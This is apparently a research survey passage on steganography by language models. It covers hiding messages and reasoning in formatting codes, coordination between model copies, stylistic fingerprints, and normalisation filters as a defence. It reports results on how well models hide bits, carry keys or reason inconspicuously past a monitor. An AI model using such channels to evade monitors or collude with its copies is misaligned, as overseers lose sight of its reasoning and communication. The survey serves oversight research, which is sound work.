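The models in the loan office learned their codes from examples, and each summary carried a single bit. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) tested longer messages of five to ten values, encoded in capitals, Markdown, whitespace and line breaks. They also varied how much help the models got, from a short description of the code to thousands of training steps.

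### Messaging, illegible reasoning and hidden reasoning

Schulz and colleagues distinguish three behaviours. In messaging, the model already has the values and only has to write an ordinary answer whose formatting records them. In illegible reasoning, it works through a problem in code words that make no sense to a reader, and doesn't pretend to be writing about anything else. In hidden reasoning, it works through the problem in the formatting of an answer to an unrelated question. (They call the illegible kind "encoded reasoning", a phrase that Roger and Greenblatt had used for the hidden kind.)

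Messaging matters most for two cooperating instances, since the sender usually has its message before it starts writing. Hidden reasoning matters more to people who oversee a single model by reading its chain of thought. They can argue that if a model needs to write down the steps to work out a complicated plan, and the steps aren't there, it probably has no such plan. That argument fails if the model can hide the steps in its formatting. Mathew et al. and Skaf et al. had already shown that training against a monitor can produce messaging and illegible reasoning, but they left open whether it would also produce hidden reasoning.

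The hidden problems are simple. In one, the model tracks a ball under five cups while someone rearranges them. In another, it keeps a running total and notes whether the total is odd or even, or its remainder after division by three. In each problem, the model has to record the result of each step in its answer and then state the final result openly. For messaging, the model gets the intermediate results and only has to record them.

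Tracking the cups is a stricter test than working out whether a list of numbers has an odd total. A language model can do the latter internally, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the steps in the text. Computer scientists believe that a model of this type can't track the cups internally over long sequences, although it may be able to for ten moves.

Schulz and colleagues gave eight models a description of the code and some worked examples. They trained a model with 35 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and made one comparison run with a model of 397 billion. They also gave six models, with 30 to 975 billion parameters, supervised training on correctly coded answers. They switched off the models' separate chain of thought in all these tests. The monitor, GPT-5-mini, didn't know the code and scored each answer from 1 to 10 for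 anything that seemed to be there for an unrelated reason. They counted a score of 3 or less as inconspicuous.

### Passing on a given message

Several models could pass on a message accurately and inconspicuously without extra training. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, recorded ten numbers from 0 to 4 in Markdown styling and got 87% of them right. Its answers had an average suspicion score of 1.2, within the range of 1.0 to 1.5 for ordinary answers. GPT-5.5 could pass on a message from a description of the code, without examples.

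A free choice among five values can carry 2.3 bits, so ten such choices in one answer could carry 23 bits. If Gemini's errors were independent and spread evenly over the four wrong values, its 87% accuracy would reduce this to about 15 bits per answer. Nine answers could then carry a 128-bit encryption key, which would take 128 loan summaries with the heading code.

Reinforcement learning taught the 35-billion-parameter model to pass five bits per answer almost perfectly within about a hundred steps, while its suspicion score fell from 2.6 to 1.1. Supervised training also taught all six models to pass messages.

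*StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 18 ways to hide a message in text, reports more mixed results. Supervised training worked well for codes in the choice of individual words, with only 0.2% to 3.2% of the bits wrong in the best cases, but it was far less reliable for codes that required control over the structure of the text. This is compatible with the results of Schulz and colleagues if success depends on whether a model can encode each value locally. Their formatting codes attach each value to one word, one gap or one sentence, so the model never has to plan the layout of a whole document.

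### Reasoning inside an ordinary answer

Hidden reasoning was much harder. When the models had only a description and examples, none of them tracked the ball more accurately by recording hidden steps than by answering immediately. They typically encoded the first few positions correctly and then did no better than guessing. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models had worked out those first positions internally and then written them down, which is messaging rather than reasoning. More examples didn't help GPT-5.5 with hidden reasoning, though a few were enough to teach it illegible reasoning.

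The one small exception was in the task with odd and even totals, where GPT-5.5 used a code in capitals. All 49 of its inconspicuous answers were right, compared with 45 of 50 when it answered immediately. Schulz and colleagues report a p-value of 0.023, but an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.06, which is weak evidence when several models are compared.

Reinforcement learning didn't close the gap. After 760 steps, the 35-billion-parameter model encoded 69% of the values correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Two correct values followed by three guesses would average 70%, so the model had apparently learned to write down the values it could work out internally and guessed the rest.

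Supervised training worked better. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to encode 95% of the values correctly. The running total used a Markdown code, and the cups used a code in the spaces.

| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, hidden reasoning | Cups, messaging | Cups, hidden reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not within 1,400 |
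| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Models learned hidden reasoning in six of the eleven cases, and it took them 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence that the models can't learn it, because Qwen on the cups and Inkling on the running total got only twice as many steps as they had needed for messaging, and every success took more than that.

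The ability can also appear suddenly. Qwen first encoded a running total correctly from start to finish at step 4,300. Its success rate stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then rose above 90% within roughly 900 steps. A developer who tested it at step 9,000 would have concluded that it had hardly learned anything.

To check whether the successful models were reading their own codes, Schulz and colleagues changed one recorded value and let the model continue. When the error came after the first three or four values, some models carried it forward and others lost track, but none reliably returned to the correct sequence. This is good evidence that the models depended on what they had written.

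Better answers alone don't show that a model is reasoning through a formatting code. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 got about 76% of answers right on a task that involved tracking a changing state when it was trying to hide its reasoning, compared with 72% when it wasn't. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of similar ability. The instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the task again, and adding that explanation to the ordinary instructions raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points in six of the seven models. Two models still did a few points better with one of the codes, but the code in their answers didn't contain the right values. Trying to write the code may have helped them go through the task one step at a time.

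Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is so much harder than its parts because the model has too much to do at once, but they didn't test this explanation. The model must read the last value, work out the next one, encode it, and write a sensible answer to a different question. Messaging and illegible reasoning each leave out part of this work.

### The knapsack exception

Hidden reasoning was much easier in one task, a knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The model tried a series of random packings and kept the best one, and it could record the steps of the hidden problem in its choice of packings.

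Given a description and examples, GPT-5.5 used these formatting choices to track a state that switched between 0 and 1 over 24 steps. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written reasoning and 50% expected from guessing. It also recorded the intermediate states correctly throughout, so one answer could hold 24 bits. The other eight models in this test lost track before the end, most of them within the first few steps.

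With reinforcement learning that rewarded every correctly encoded value, the 35-billion-parameter model learned a nine-step version in about twenty training steps. In a more realistic run, the reward for accuracy depended only on the final answer. The smaller model learned nothing in 40 steps, but the 397-billion-parameter model was always right by step 30. It had also learned to record all the intermediate values without being rewarded for it. However, its average suspicion score was 5.2, and still around 4 near the end, so by the paper's threshold it had not yet learned to be inconspicuous.

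Schulz and colleagues attribute the exception to arbitrary choices. It doesn't matter much which packing the model tries next, so when choosing one it can focus on the hidden problem alone. They point out that the records of AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program.

The knapsack code is a content channel, because each packing describes a different attempt by the model. The code would survive normalising the layout, or paraphrasing that kept the details. The easiest hidden reasoning in the study therefore didn't use formatting.

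### Can another copy read the code?

In most of these tests a program decoded the answers, so they show that a model can write a code but not that another instance can read it. In the one condition that tested reading, the model devised and described its own code, then wrote an answer that used it. A fresh copy received the description and the answer, with none of the first copy's other context, and tried to recover the values.

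Within 140 steps of reinforcement learning, the fresh copy recovered 99% of the bits in ten-bit messages. If errors were independent, about nine in ten messages would be recovered without error. In the same setting, accuracy on hidden reasoning stayed between 54% and 59%, barely above guessing. The model could encode messages in wording as well as formatting, so the 99% can't be attributed to formatting alone.

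Two instances can therefore share a code if one can give the other a description of it, though a monitor could read the description too.

When a convention leaves out details, some models recover the hidden message far more often than others. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 7,200 answers in which three models had hidden short messages. Some of the instructions specified how to turn a message into symbols but not where in the text to put them. In these cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash often encoded the symbols in the lengths or first letters of its words. From 158 texts with one of these patterns, nearly all written by Gemini, a separate run of Gemini recovered 157 messages, while GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

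These channels use wording rather than formatting, but they suggest that copies of a model can sometimes agree on a missing part of a code without discussing it. The copies may lose their advantage once someone works out the pattern. When Tailor and colleagues told the other models how to find the symbols in a sample of 72 texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 5 correct messages to 57, and GPT-5.4-mini from 16 to 30. Claude had struggled mainly because it didn't know where to look, so a monitor who discovers a convention could probably use a different model to read it.

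Gemini also seems to have guessed some of what it read. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of a hidden message, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases, perhaps because it corrected the change as a spelling mistake. When they replaced the whole message, it nearly always returned the new one. A reader can correct an ordinary word this way but not a random encryption key, so recovery rates for words may overstate how well other payloads would be recovered.

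### Copies with no agreed code

No published study appears to have tested formatting codes between copies that had no convention at all. The closest evidence concerns wording.

In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) had two isolated copies of a model play a game. The sender saw two words, knew which was the target, and described both. The receiver saw the words and the descriptions and tried to pick the target. Each pair was played twice, with a different target each time, and counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times, so guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

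When the senders could write anything, five of the seven models scored above 90%, often by stating which word was the target. The senders then had to avoid obvious hints, and GPT-4o-mini checked their descriptions for such hints. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92%, which corresponds to winning about 96% of single games. Gemini 3 Flash scored 64%, and the other five models scored below 40%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result shows that a strong model can sometimes send one bit to a copy without an agreed code. But the signals were often crude. In one example, the sender worked the word "target" into a description of boxing. GPT-4o-mini looked only for explicit hints, and a monitor who knew about the game would probably have noticed many of the others. The receiver also knew there was a signal to find. Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination in a few informal attempts where it didn't know this,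 and an instance reading a routine report usually wouldn't know either.

The comparison between models exaggerates the benefit of identical weights. Copies of the same model scored 100%, and pairs of different models scored between 40% and 83%. But the test used 30 word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies, so the 100% was guaranteed.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often make the same arbitrary choice without communicating, especially if they belong to the same family. A formatting code requires models to agree on several such choices at once.

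Agents can also build a convention through experience. In *Despite Instructions*, a sender wrote summaries of a public report and was told to keep one of four possible findings secret. After each summary, the receiver guessed the finding, and both agents learned whether the guess was right. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents got 98.8% of the findings right, compared with 25% by chance. When the receiver lost its record of the earlier rounds, it got only 26%. The convention was mostly in the agents' history rather than in their weights, so a copy without that history couldn't use it. The signal was in the wording, so it is unknown whether agents would develop a formatting code as easily.

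### What the tests left out

The suspicion scores came from one monitor, GPT-5-mini, and show only whether the text looked odd to a model that didn't know the code. The monitor passed 93% of the openings with coded spaces, compared with 95% of those without a code. A simple program that looks for double spaces would have caught most of the coded openings. The monitor noticed Markdown codes more often. When its instructions mentioned hidden information, it passed 64% of the complete answers with a Markdown code, compared with 99% of the clean answers.

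In these experiments, the reader received the writer's text unaltered. Normalising spaces, line breaks, bold and italics would remove the codes in those features, however well a model had learned them. Capitals are harder to normalise because names and abbreviations need them.

The failures of hidden reasoning offer limited reassurance, because Schulz and colleagues could use their strongest training methods only on models below the frontier. They tested the most capable models with only descriptions and examples. In the knapsack tests, only the strongest model succeeded from examples, and only the larger model learned when the reward depended on the final answer.

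The tests also measure what models can do when asked or trained to do it, so the results are not evidence that models would hide messages on their own. Claude models often refused to attempt the general formatting codes, so Schulz and colleagues left these models out of those tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did not refuse the knapsack version, although the instructions for that version also asked for a hidden message. Whether a model agrees to use a code may therefore depend on how the request looks. Even if a model always refused, that would not show what it does when nobody asks.

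## Formatting habits that identify a model without any intent

A model's formatting carries some information about where a text came from, even when nobody asks the model to hide anything. Some models put a bold label in front of every list item, while others rarely use bold. A program trained on enough examples can use these habits to guess which model wrote a new text.

### Guessing the model with the words masked

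Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. They then repeated the test with the words replaced by "xxx", leaving only the Markdown (bold, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullets and code blocks).

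They did the same with small versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. A model without that training, called a base model, only continues the text it receives.

| Models | Guessing | Full text | Markdown only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five chat models | 20% | 97.1% | 73.1% |
| Four instruction-trained models | 25% | 96.3% | 77.7% |
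| Base versions of those four | 25% | 87.3% | 38.5% |

With the words masked, the classifier could still identify the right chat model 73.1% of the time. Claude often used no bold or headings, while ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each numbered item. The masked answers still showed how many items and headings there were, so some of this accuracy probably reflects how much each model wrote rather than how it styled its answer.

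The base models' formatting differed slightly. Sun and colleagues describe the result for these models as near chance, but with 4,000 test texts, luck would rarely move the score by more than a point or two.

Asking for plain text doesn't remove all of these habits. When the instruction-trained models were asked to avoid lists, bold and Markdown, a classifier reading the full text still identified the right model 91.4% of the time. Most of that accuracy must come from the words, but some layout can survive too. In one published sample, Llama dropped the numbers and bold from a list of cheeses but still gave each cheese its own line, starting with its name and a colon.

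### Where the habits come from

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) suggests that models first pick up Markdown from their training data. Sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange use it for most of their text, and well-known training collections draw heavily on them. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their training data is Markdown. In a small test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 28 Markdown features across ten essays, so it had learned the notation before anyone trained it to chat.

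Later training can strengthen or weaken the habit. The instruction-trained version of the same Llama model used only five Markdown features in ten essays. Across twelve models writing essays without formatting instructions, the rate ranged from zero in GPT-5.4 to more than six per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1.

Freeburg also argues that the long dashes common in AI prose are a remnant of Markdown. The evidence for this is weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 used little Markdown but about nine long dashes per 1,000 words, while Llama 3.1 8B used twice as much Markdown and no long dashes. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to test, because training could have amplified the habit in models with a high rate and suppressed it in models with a low rate.

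Preference training is a better-documented source of differences. People or models judge which of two answers is better, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave judges pairs of answers that were identical except for one formatting feature. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text about 90% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time.

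A reward model needs very few examples to learn such a preference. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs favouring lists, equal to 0.7% of the training data, a reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Chat models trained with these reward models then used more bold text and more lists. A small, unnoticed difference in training data could therefore give two companies' models quite different formatting styles.

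Habits also pass from one model to another. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen base model on answers written by Llama and another on answers written by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When the researchers instead trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These tests used the full text, so they don't show how much of what the models picked up was formatting.

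OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a similar habit, in word choice rather than formatting, to a training reward. The reward was meant to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality, but it happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data it had used to train a later model. Someone who saw only that the mentions were increasing might have suspected that the model was using them as a code.

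Unusual space characters have already raised suspicions of deliberate marking. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, the company Rumi Technologies found narrow no-break spaces in long texts by OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reportedly told Rumi that the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", not a watermark. On OpenAI's user forum, the user Patrik reported that GPT-5 put the same character in headings, table headers and some ordinary prose.

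OpenAI's explanation is available only second-hand, and Aragon Research doubts it because the spaces seemed to follow a pattern. But a habit learned in training would follow a pattern too, so regular placement is poor evidence of intent. A program that looks for strange spaces, perhaps to find Innamark messages, would flag these texts whether or not the spaces were intentional.

### What stripping and paraphrasing remove

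Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how well a model can still be identified from its text after different kinds of editing. They gave 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One classifier used 25 measurements of layout, punctuation, length and repetition. Another used the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters.

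They then edited the answers in stages, first cutting as many as 15 words from each end to remove stock openings and closings, then removing the formatting, and finally removing capitals, punctuation and symbols. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the original answers.

| Version of the answer | Layout and punctuation | Word choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 52.4% | 80.1% |
| Ends cut | 48.8% | 76.3% |
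| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 72.5% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 67.8% |
| Full paraphrase of the original | 48.1% | 68.2% |
| Full paraphrase, then all the removals | 23.1% | 53.9% |

When the classifier used word choice, it kept roughly 82% of its advantage over guessing after either paraphrasing or the strongest stripping. When it used layout and punctuation, it kept 89% after paraphrasing but only 33% after stripping. This fits the loan summaries, where a paraphraser replaced much of the wording but copied the headings.

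The paraphraser's instructions again explain part of the result. Modarres and colleagues told it to keep the broad organisation of paragraphs and lists and to stay within about 15% of the original length. A paraphraser told to change the layout would presumably have removed more, so the 48.1% reflects what remains after paraphrasing under instructions to preserve structure.

The last stage of stripping removed capital letters, punctuation and line breaks. The fall from 41.9% to 25.6% probably came mostly from losing the punctuation and line breaks, because many of the 25 measurements depend on them and none counts capital letters. That left mainly length and repetition to measure. So although 25.6% is twice the rate expected from guessing, it's weak evidence that any formatting survived.

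In the paraphrasing test by Sun and colleagues, a classifier still identified the five chat models 91.4% of the time after GPT-4o mini had paraphrased their answers. They took this as a sign that the models differ in meaning as well as wording, but given the results above, some of that accuracy may come from formatting that the paraphraser copied. Their published sample of a paraphrase keeps all eleven numbered items in order, each with a bold label. When GPT-4o mini instead summarised each answer in one paragraph, accuracy fell to 58.1%, although a summary also leaves out much of the content.

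Layout habits partly carry over between languages. Modarres and colleagues trained the layout classifier on English answers and tested it on answers in Persian and Chinese. It was right about 35% of the time in both languages, nearly three times the rate expected from guessing. The layout of a translated message may therefore still help identify the model that wrote it.

### The background a monitor has to know

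How hard it is for a monitor to find a formatting code among these habits depends on what the model normally does. Suppose a model numbers 30% of its lists and uses dashes for the rest, choosing independently each time. A sender that hides random bits in this choice would number half of its lists. The relative entropy, Cachin's measure of how much the two patterns differ, is then about 0.12 bits per list. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the monitor's chance of missing the code would halve with roughly every eight additional lists.

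If the model normally numbers 45% of its lists, the figure drops to about 0.007 bits, and the monitor needs around 140 more lists for the same improvement.

The calculation assumes that the monitor knows the normal rate, which can change with the task. When Modarres and colleagues tested the layout classifier on a new set of prompts, it identified the model in 82% of answers giving advice or making an argument, but in only 29% of rewritten passages and 28% of texts combining several sources. Rewriting and combining sources leave a model less freedom, and many messages between agents involve such tasks. The low scores show that the models resembled one another on these tasks. They don't show how much each model varied from one text to the next, so a monitor would have to measure that separately.

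Ordinary training also changes a model's formatting habits. Modarres and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on maths problems, with no hidden code. A classifier that used only layout, punctuation, length and repetition could tell the trained versions from the originals 59% of the time for Llama and 68% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier using the same features could tell two releases of DeepSeek V4 apart 58% of the time.

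This complicates comparing a model with a copy from before its latest training. The two may format their answers differently even if the training taught no hidden code, so a monitor who treats every difference as suspicious will raise false alarms. A more informative test would be whether the formatting changes with something the sender knows and the reader isn't supposed to learn, such as the applicant's nationality in the loan experiment.

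Even that check can't prove intent. An instance that has just read a manual full of numbered steps may be more likely to number its own list, and so reveal something about a file the receiver has never seen. It would be leaking information without using a code. If any reader could draw the same conclusion, the leak would also produce no steganographic gap.

### Recognising a copy

If a simple classifier can identify a model by its formatting, another instance of that model might recognise its own style. The evidence for this is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models had some ability to distinguish their own outputs from those of people and other models, and that further training made them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found no consistent self-recognition,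 and the models they tested picked the answer they rated best.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most models rarely identified a text as their own, whether or not they had written it. When asked to pick the author from a list of ten models, they did little better than guessing. Training to follow instructions may help. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a study in which an instruction-trained Llama model recognised its own text across several tasks, while its base version did poorly.

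A model's activations may also contain information about authorship that its answers don't reveal. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a classifier that read a model's activations could distinguish the model's own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. Telling a model's text from a person's is easier than telling it from another model's. The classifier was also a separate tool with access to activations, which a receiving instance wouldn't normally have.

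Recognising the sender is also different from receiving a message that the sender chose. If a text is equally likely to come from any of eight models, knowing which one wrote it gives log₂(8), or three, bits of information. The layout classifier's 52.4% accuracy corresponds to about 0.67 bits per answer if its errors are spread evenly over the other seven models. More answers from the same model make the identification more certain, but the total can never exceed three bits, because all the answers help identify the same sender.

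If the receiver already knows that the sender is a copy of itself, the sender's usual style adds no information. The heading code in the loan summaries, however, conveyed a new bit in each summary because the sender's choice depended on the applicant.

Recognition could still matter to cooperating instances. A receiver that recognises its own style might infer that a text probably came from a copy and that a shared convention, if they have one, could apply. Recognition could also influence a decision without any hidden message. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also tended to prefer it, so an instance reviewing reports from several models might favour those written by its copies. But a similar style doesn't reliably show that two texts came from the same model. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier without Grok's answers, it attributed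 82.8% of those answers to ChatGPT.

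## A filter that normalises an agent's outgoing messages

Normalising messages is a more dependable defence against formatting channels than paraphrasing them. A developer has to test a paraphraser to find out what it removes, but can often prove in advance that a fixed rule will stop a formatting choice from carrying information, whatever code the sender and receiver share. The proof covers only the features that the rule covers, and some features can't be standardised without damaging the message.

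### Why identical outputs carry zero bits

Suppose a filter turns every bullet into a hyphen. If two versions of a report differ only in their bullets, the receiver gets the same text either way. Even with a key or shared habit, it can't tell from that text which version was sent, so the choice of bullet carries zero bits.

To state this generally, let X be the variant that the sender chooses and Y the text that leaves the filter. The information that Y gives about X is

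I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after reading Y. If every variant leads to the same Y, reading it changes nothing, so the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. If the filter leaves d different outputs, the choice can carry at most log₂(d) bits.

The filter removes all the information hidden in the formatting it normalises, however many messages are sent. A receiver therefore can't add up faint traces over many messages, as it can with a watermark in a long text. The filter also works without detecting the hidden message. It destroys the payload even when the sender uses each bullet character exactly as often as the model normally does, which leaves no statistical trace.

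Replacing each bullet with a random one would work equally well, provided the filter's choices didn't depend on the sender's. A fixed standard is easier to test, because a developer can run several variants of a text through the filter and check that the outputs match exactly.

The rule has to apply to every part of a message. Metere also tested filters on images where a sender had hidden bits in the blue value of each pixel. One filter treated only one of the three colours at each pixel, picked at random, so it left two thirds of the blue values unchanged. The receiver got 83% of the bits right, as expected from reading two thirds perfectly and guessing the rest. A language model that standardises some lists and overlooks others leaves a similar gap, as the mild paraphraser did in the loan experiment.

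### From firewalls to text

The idea has a precedent in network security. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) noted that people had discussed active monitors for nearly twenty years without publishing one that could stop hidden messages on a network. Fisk and colleagues built one to work as part of a firewall.

They distinguish structured carriers, such as internet traffic, from unstructured ones, such as images. No specification defines which details of a photograph matter. A monitor can add noise to the image, but only as much as viewers will accept. Noise in a data packet could break the connection, but technical specifications define what each part of a packet means, so the monitor can work out which values are interchangeable and standardise them.

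Fisk and colleagues call the guiding principle minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that is good enough for users but destroys the hidden message. For images, human perception determines that level. For structured traffic, they conclude that a monitor can completely eliminate certain covert channels with high assurance.

An agent's message usually mixes content that has a specification, such as data records and Markdown, with content that doesn't. No specification determines whether two paragraphs could swap places, for example, so normalisation gets harder as it moves from individual characters to the structure of a text.

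### Characters

Unicode often has several ways to write the same character. Ç, for example, can be a single code point or a plain C followed by a separate cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines a standard form called NFC, which combines such pairs where possible and puts multiple accents in a fixed order. Converting a message to NFC removes the choice between variants that should look and behave the same, so it rarely does harm.

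A stronger form, NFKC, also merges characters that look or behave differently. It turns non-breaking spaces into ordinary ones and superscripts into normal digits. It would remove most watermarks made from unusual spaces, but it can also change the meaning of a text. In a 2026 draft, *Character Model for the World Wide Web*, the web standards organisation W3C gives the example of 8½, which becomes 81/2. Similarly, 10⁹ becomes 109. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

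Both forms leave the basic characters of an English keyboard unchanged, so double spaces, capitals and list markers survive. They also leave curly apostrophes unchanged. Applying NFKC to Genius's lyrics would have removed the special spaces and kept the apostrophe pattern, the reverse of what happened in 2019.

Neither form removes zero-width characters, so a filter needs another rule to delete them. Metere considers this harmless because such characters have "no legitimate use in agent text". That is roughly true of plain English, but not of every language. In Persian, the words for "alone" and "bodies" differ only by an invisible character called a zero-width non-joiner. Thai writers can use zero-width spaces to mark where words end, and the emoji for the Scottish flag contains invisible tag characters. In Metere's published example, the filter deletes all three kinds of character, so it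 could change the Persian word for "bodies" into the word for "alone".

A more careful filter would keep these characters only where they make a visible difference. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives rules of this kind for names and other identifiers. For example, it permits a non-joiner where two letters would otherwise connect. The rules still leave some room for a payload. In Tamil, most of the permitted sequences look the same with or without the invisible character.

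Look-alike letters cause a similar problem. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different codes but look identical. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of such pairs, which has about 6,565 entries according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The Consortium designed the table to spot deceptive names, not to rewrite text. A filter that replaced every character with its partner in the table would turn the digit 1 into a lower-case L, which would ruin most messages that contain numbers. Because the table and NFKC disagree about 31 characters, the result can also depend on which one a filter applies first.

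A narrower rule would replace Cyrillic letters only when they appear in an otherwise Latin word. This avoids damaging Russian text, but it misses words like "scope" when they are written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes. To catch those, the filter would have to check whether the word exists in a language that uses Cyrillic.

### Spacing and capitals

The filter can replace every run of spaces with a single space, delete spaces at the ends of lines and limit the number of blank lines. But two spaces at the end of a line create a line break in Markdown, and plain-text tables often use spaces to line up their columns.

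Programs need special treatment because their whitespace can affect what they do. Python, for example, uses indentation to show which lines belong to a loop, but a programmer can use either two or four spaces per level. A filter that works out the program's structure can indent every level by four spaces, so that the program does the same thing as before but the width of its indentation can't carry a hidden message.

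Paragraph breaks are harder to normalise. A text of 15 sentences has 14 places for a break, so its breaks can carry up to 14 bits, although many of the possible patterns would look odd. The filter could remove this choice by joining all the sentences into one paragraph. Another language model might read the result without trouble, but a person checking a long report would find it hard to read.

Capital letters carry more meaning than spaces. Lowercasing a text removes every choice of capitals, but it also turns "US" into "us" and "IT" into "it". Putting everything in capitals has the same problem, and it makes the German words "Maße" (measurements) and "Masse" (mass) identical. W3C points out that nobody can recover the lost distinctions, and that the correct rules for changing case depend on the language. Turkish, for example, has both a dotted and a dotless "i".

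Headings are easier because they are short and their meaning seldom depends on capitals. The filter can put every heading in capitals without recognising names or abbreviations. As the loan summaries showed, the body text needs a rule too. The filter could capitalise the first word of each sentence and the words on an approved list, and put everything else in lower case. Words such as "Polish" and "polish" would remain ambiguous, and a new company's name would lose its capital until someone added it to the list.

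### Markup and data fields

Markdown has two notations for bold text, asterisks and underscores, and two for main headings. A filter can remove such choices by parsing the text to work out its structure, such as a heading followed by a list of three items, and then printing each element in a single style. Messages with the same structure and words come out identical.

This depends on what the parser treats as structure. Under the CommonMark specification, a change of marker starts a new list, so a parser reads twelve items with mixed markers as several lists. A printer that preserves the structure has to keep these lists apart, which lets the receiver see whether the marker changed at each of the eleven gaps between items. Up to 11 of the original 19 bits would survive. Merging neighbouring lists removes them, as does simply replacing every marker without parsing the text. The CommonMark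 project notes that programs have disagreed about such cases. Some treat a numbered list followed directly by a dashed one as a single list, and others as two.

The order of the steps also matters. Many formats let a writer spell out a character as a numeric code, so a euro sign can appear as itself or as one of several codes. W3C's procedure for comparing texts decodes these before normalising anything, and a filter should do the same. W3C also notes that a program that combines NFKC with the removal of capitals needs to run each step twice, because one step can produce text that the other needs to change. Running the whole filter twice is a good check, since the second run should change nothing. The filter should work on the complete message, because joining two normalised pieces can produce text that isn't normalised, for instance when the second piece starts with an accent.

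After this filtering, the sender still chooses the message's structure, including which words are bold. The filter can strip bold and italics too, but a reader may then miss a warning that the sender wanted to stand out.

Agents also exchange data in JSON, a format made up of labelled fields. A record with five fields has 120 possible orders, enough to encode 6.9 bits. In *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define a standard form that fixes the order by sorting the fields by name. It also removes the spaces between elements and writes each number in one way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5. They developed it for digital signatures, which fail if the signer and the checker have even slightly different versions of a text.

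The scheme never changes the order of items in a list, because the order may matter, as in a queue of tasks. It also leaves the text inside each field unchanged, so a filter has to normalise that text separately. Very long numbers can lose their last digits, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing them as text.

### Lists, prose and order

A rule that turns every numbered list into a dashed one would remove the list code from the loan summaries, where the order of the facts doesn't matter. In a set of instructions, the same rule would leave the reader unable to follow "repeat step 3". A filter could also print every table as a series of lines, each with a row name, a column name and a value. This would preserve the facts and make the choice of layout irrelevant, but it would make the values harder to compare.

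Making a list and a paragraph come out the same is harder still. The filter could put every sentence and list item on its own line, without markers. This works if the items are complete sentences, but most are fragments, and a fixed rule can't supply the words needed to complete them. The number of items is also partly a matter of taste. A shopper might list bread and milk together or separately, and no simple rule can decide which is right.

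At this point the filter must use a language model to interpret the text, which brings back the uncertainty about what the filter will remove.

The following table shows how much each rule can achieve on an imaginary report of 201 words and 15 sentences, with four headings, twelve bullets and a data record of five fields. The figures are upper limits because the sender is free to use any combination of options, however odd it looks.

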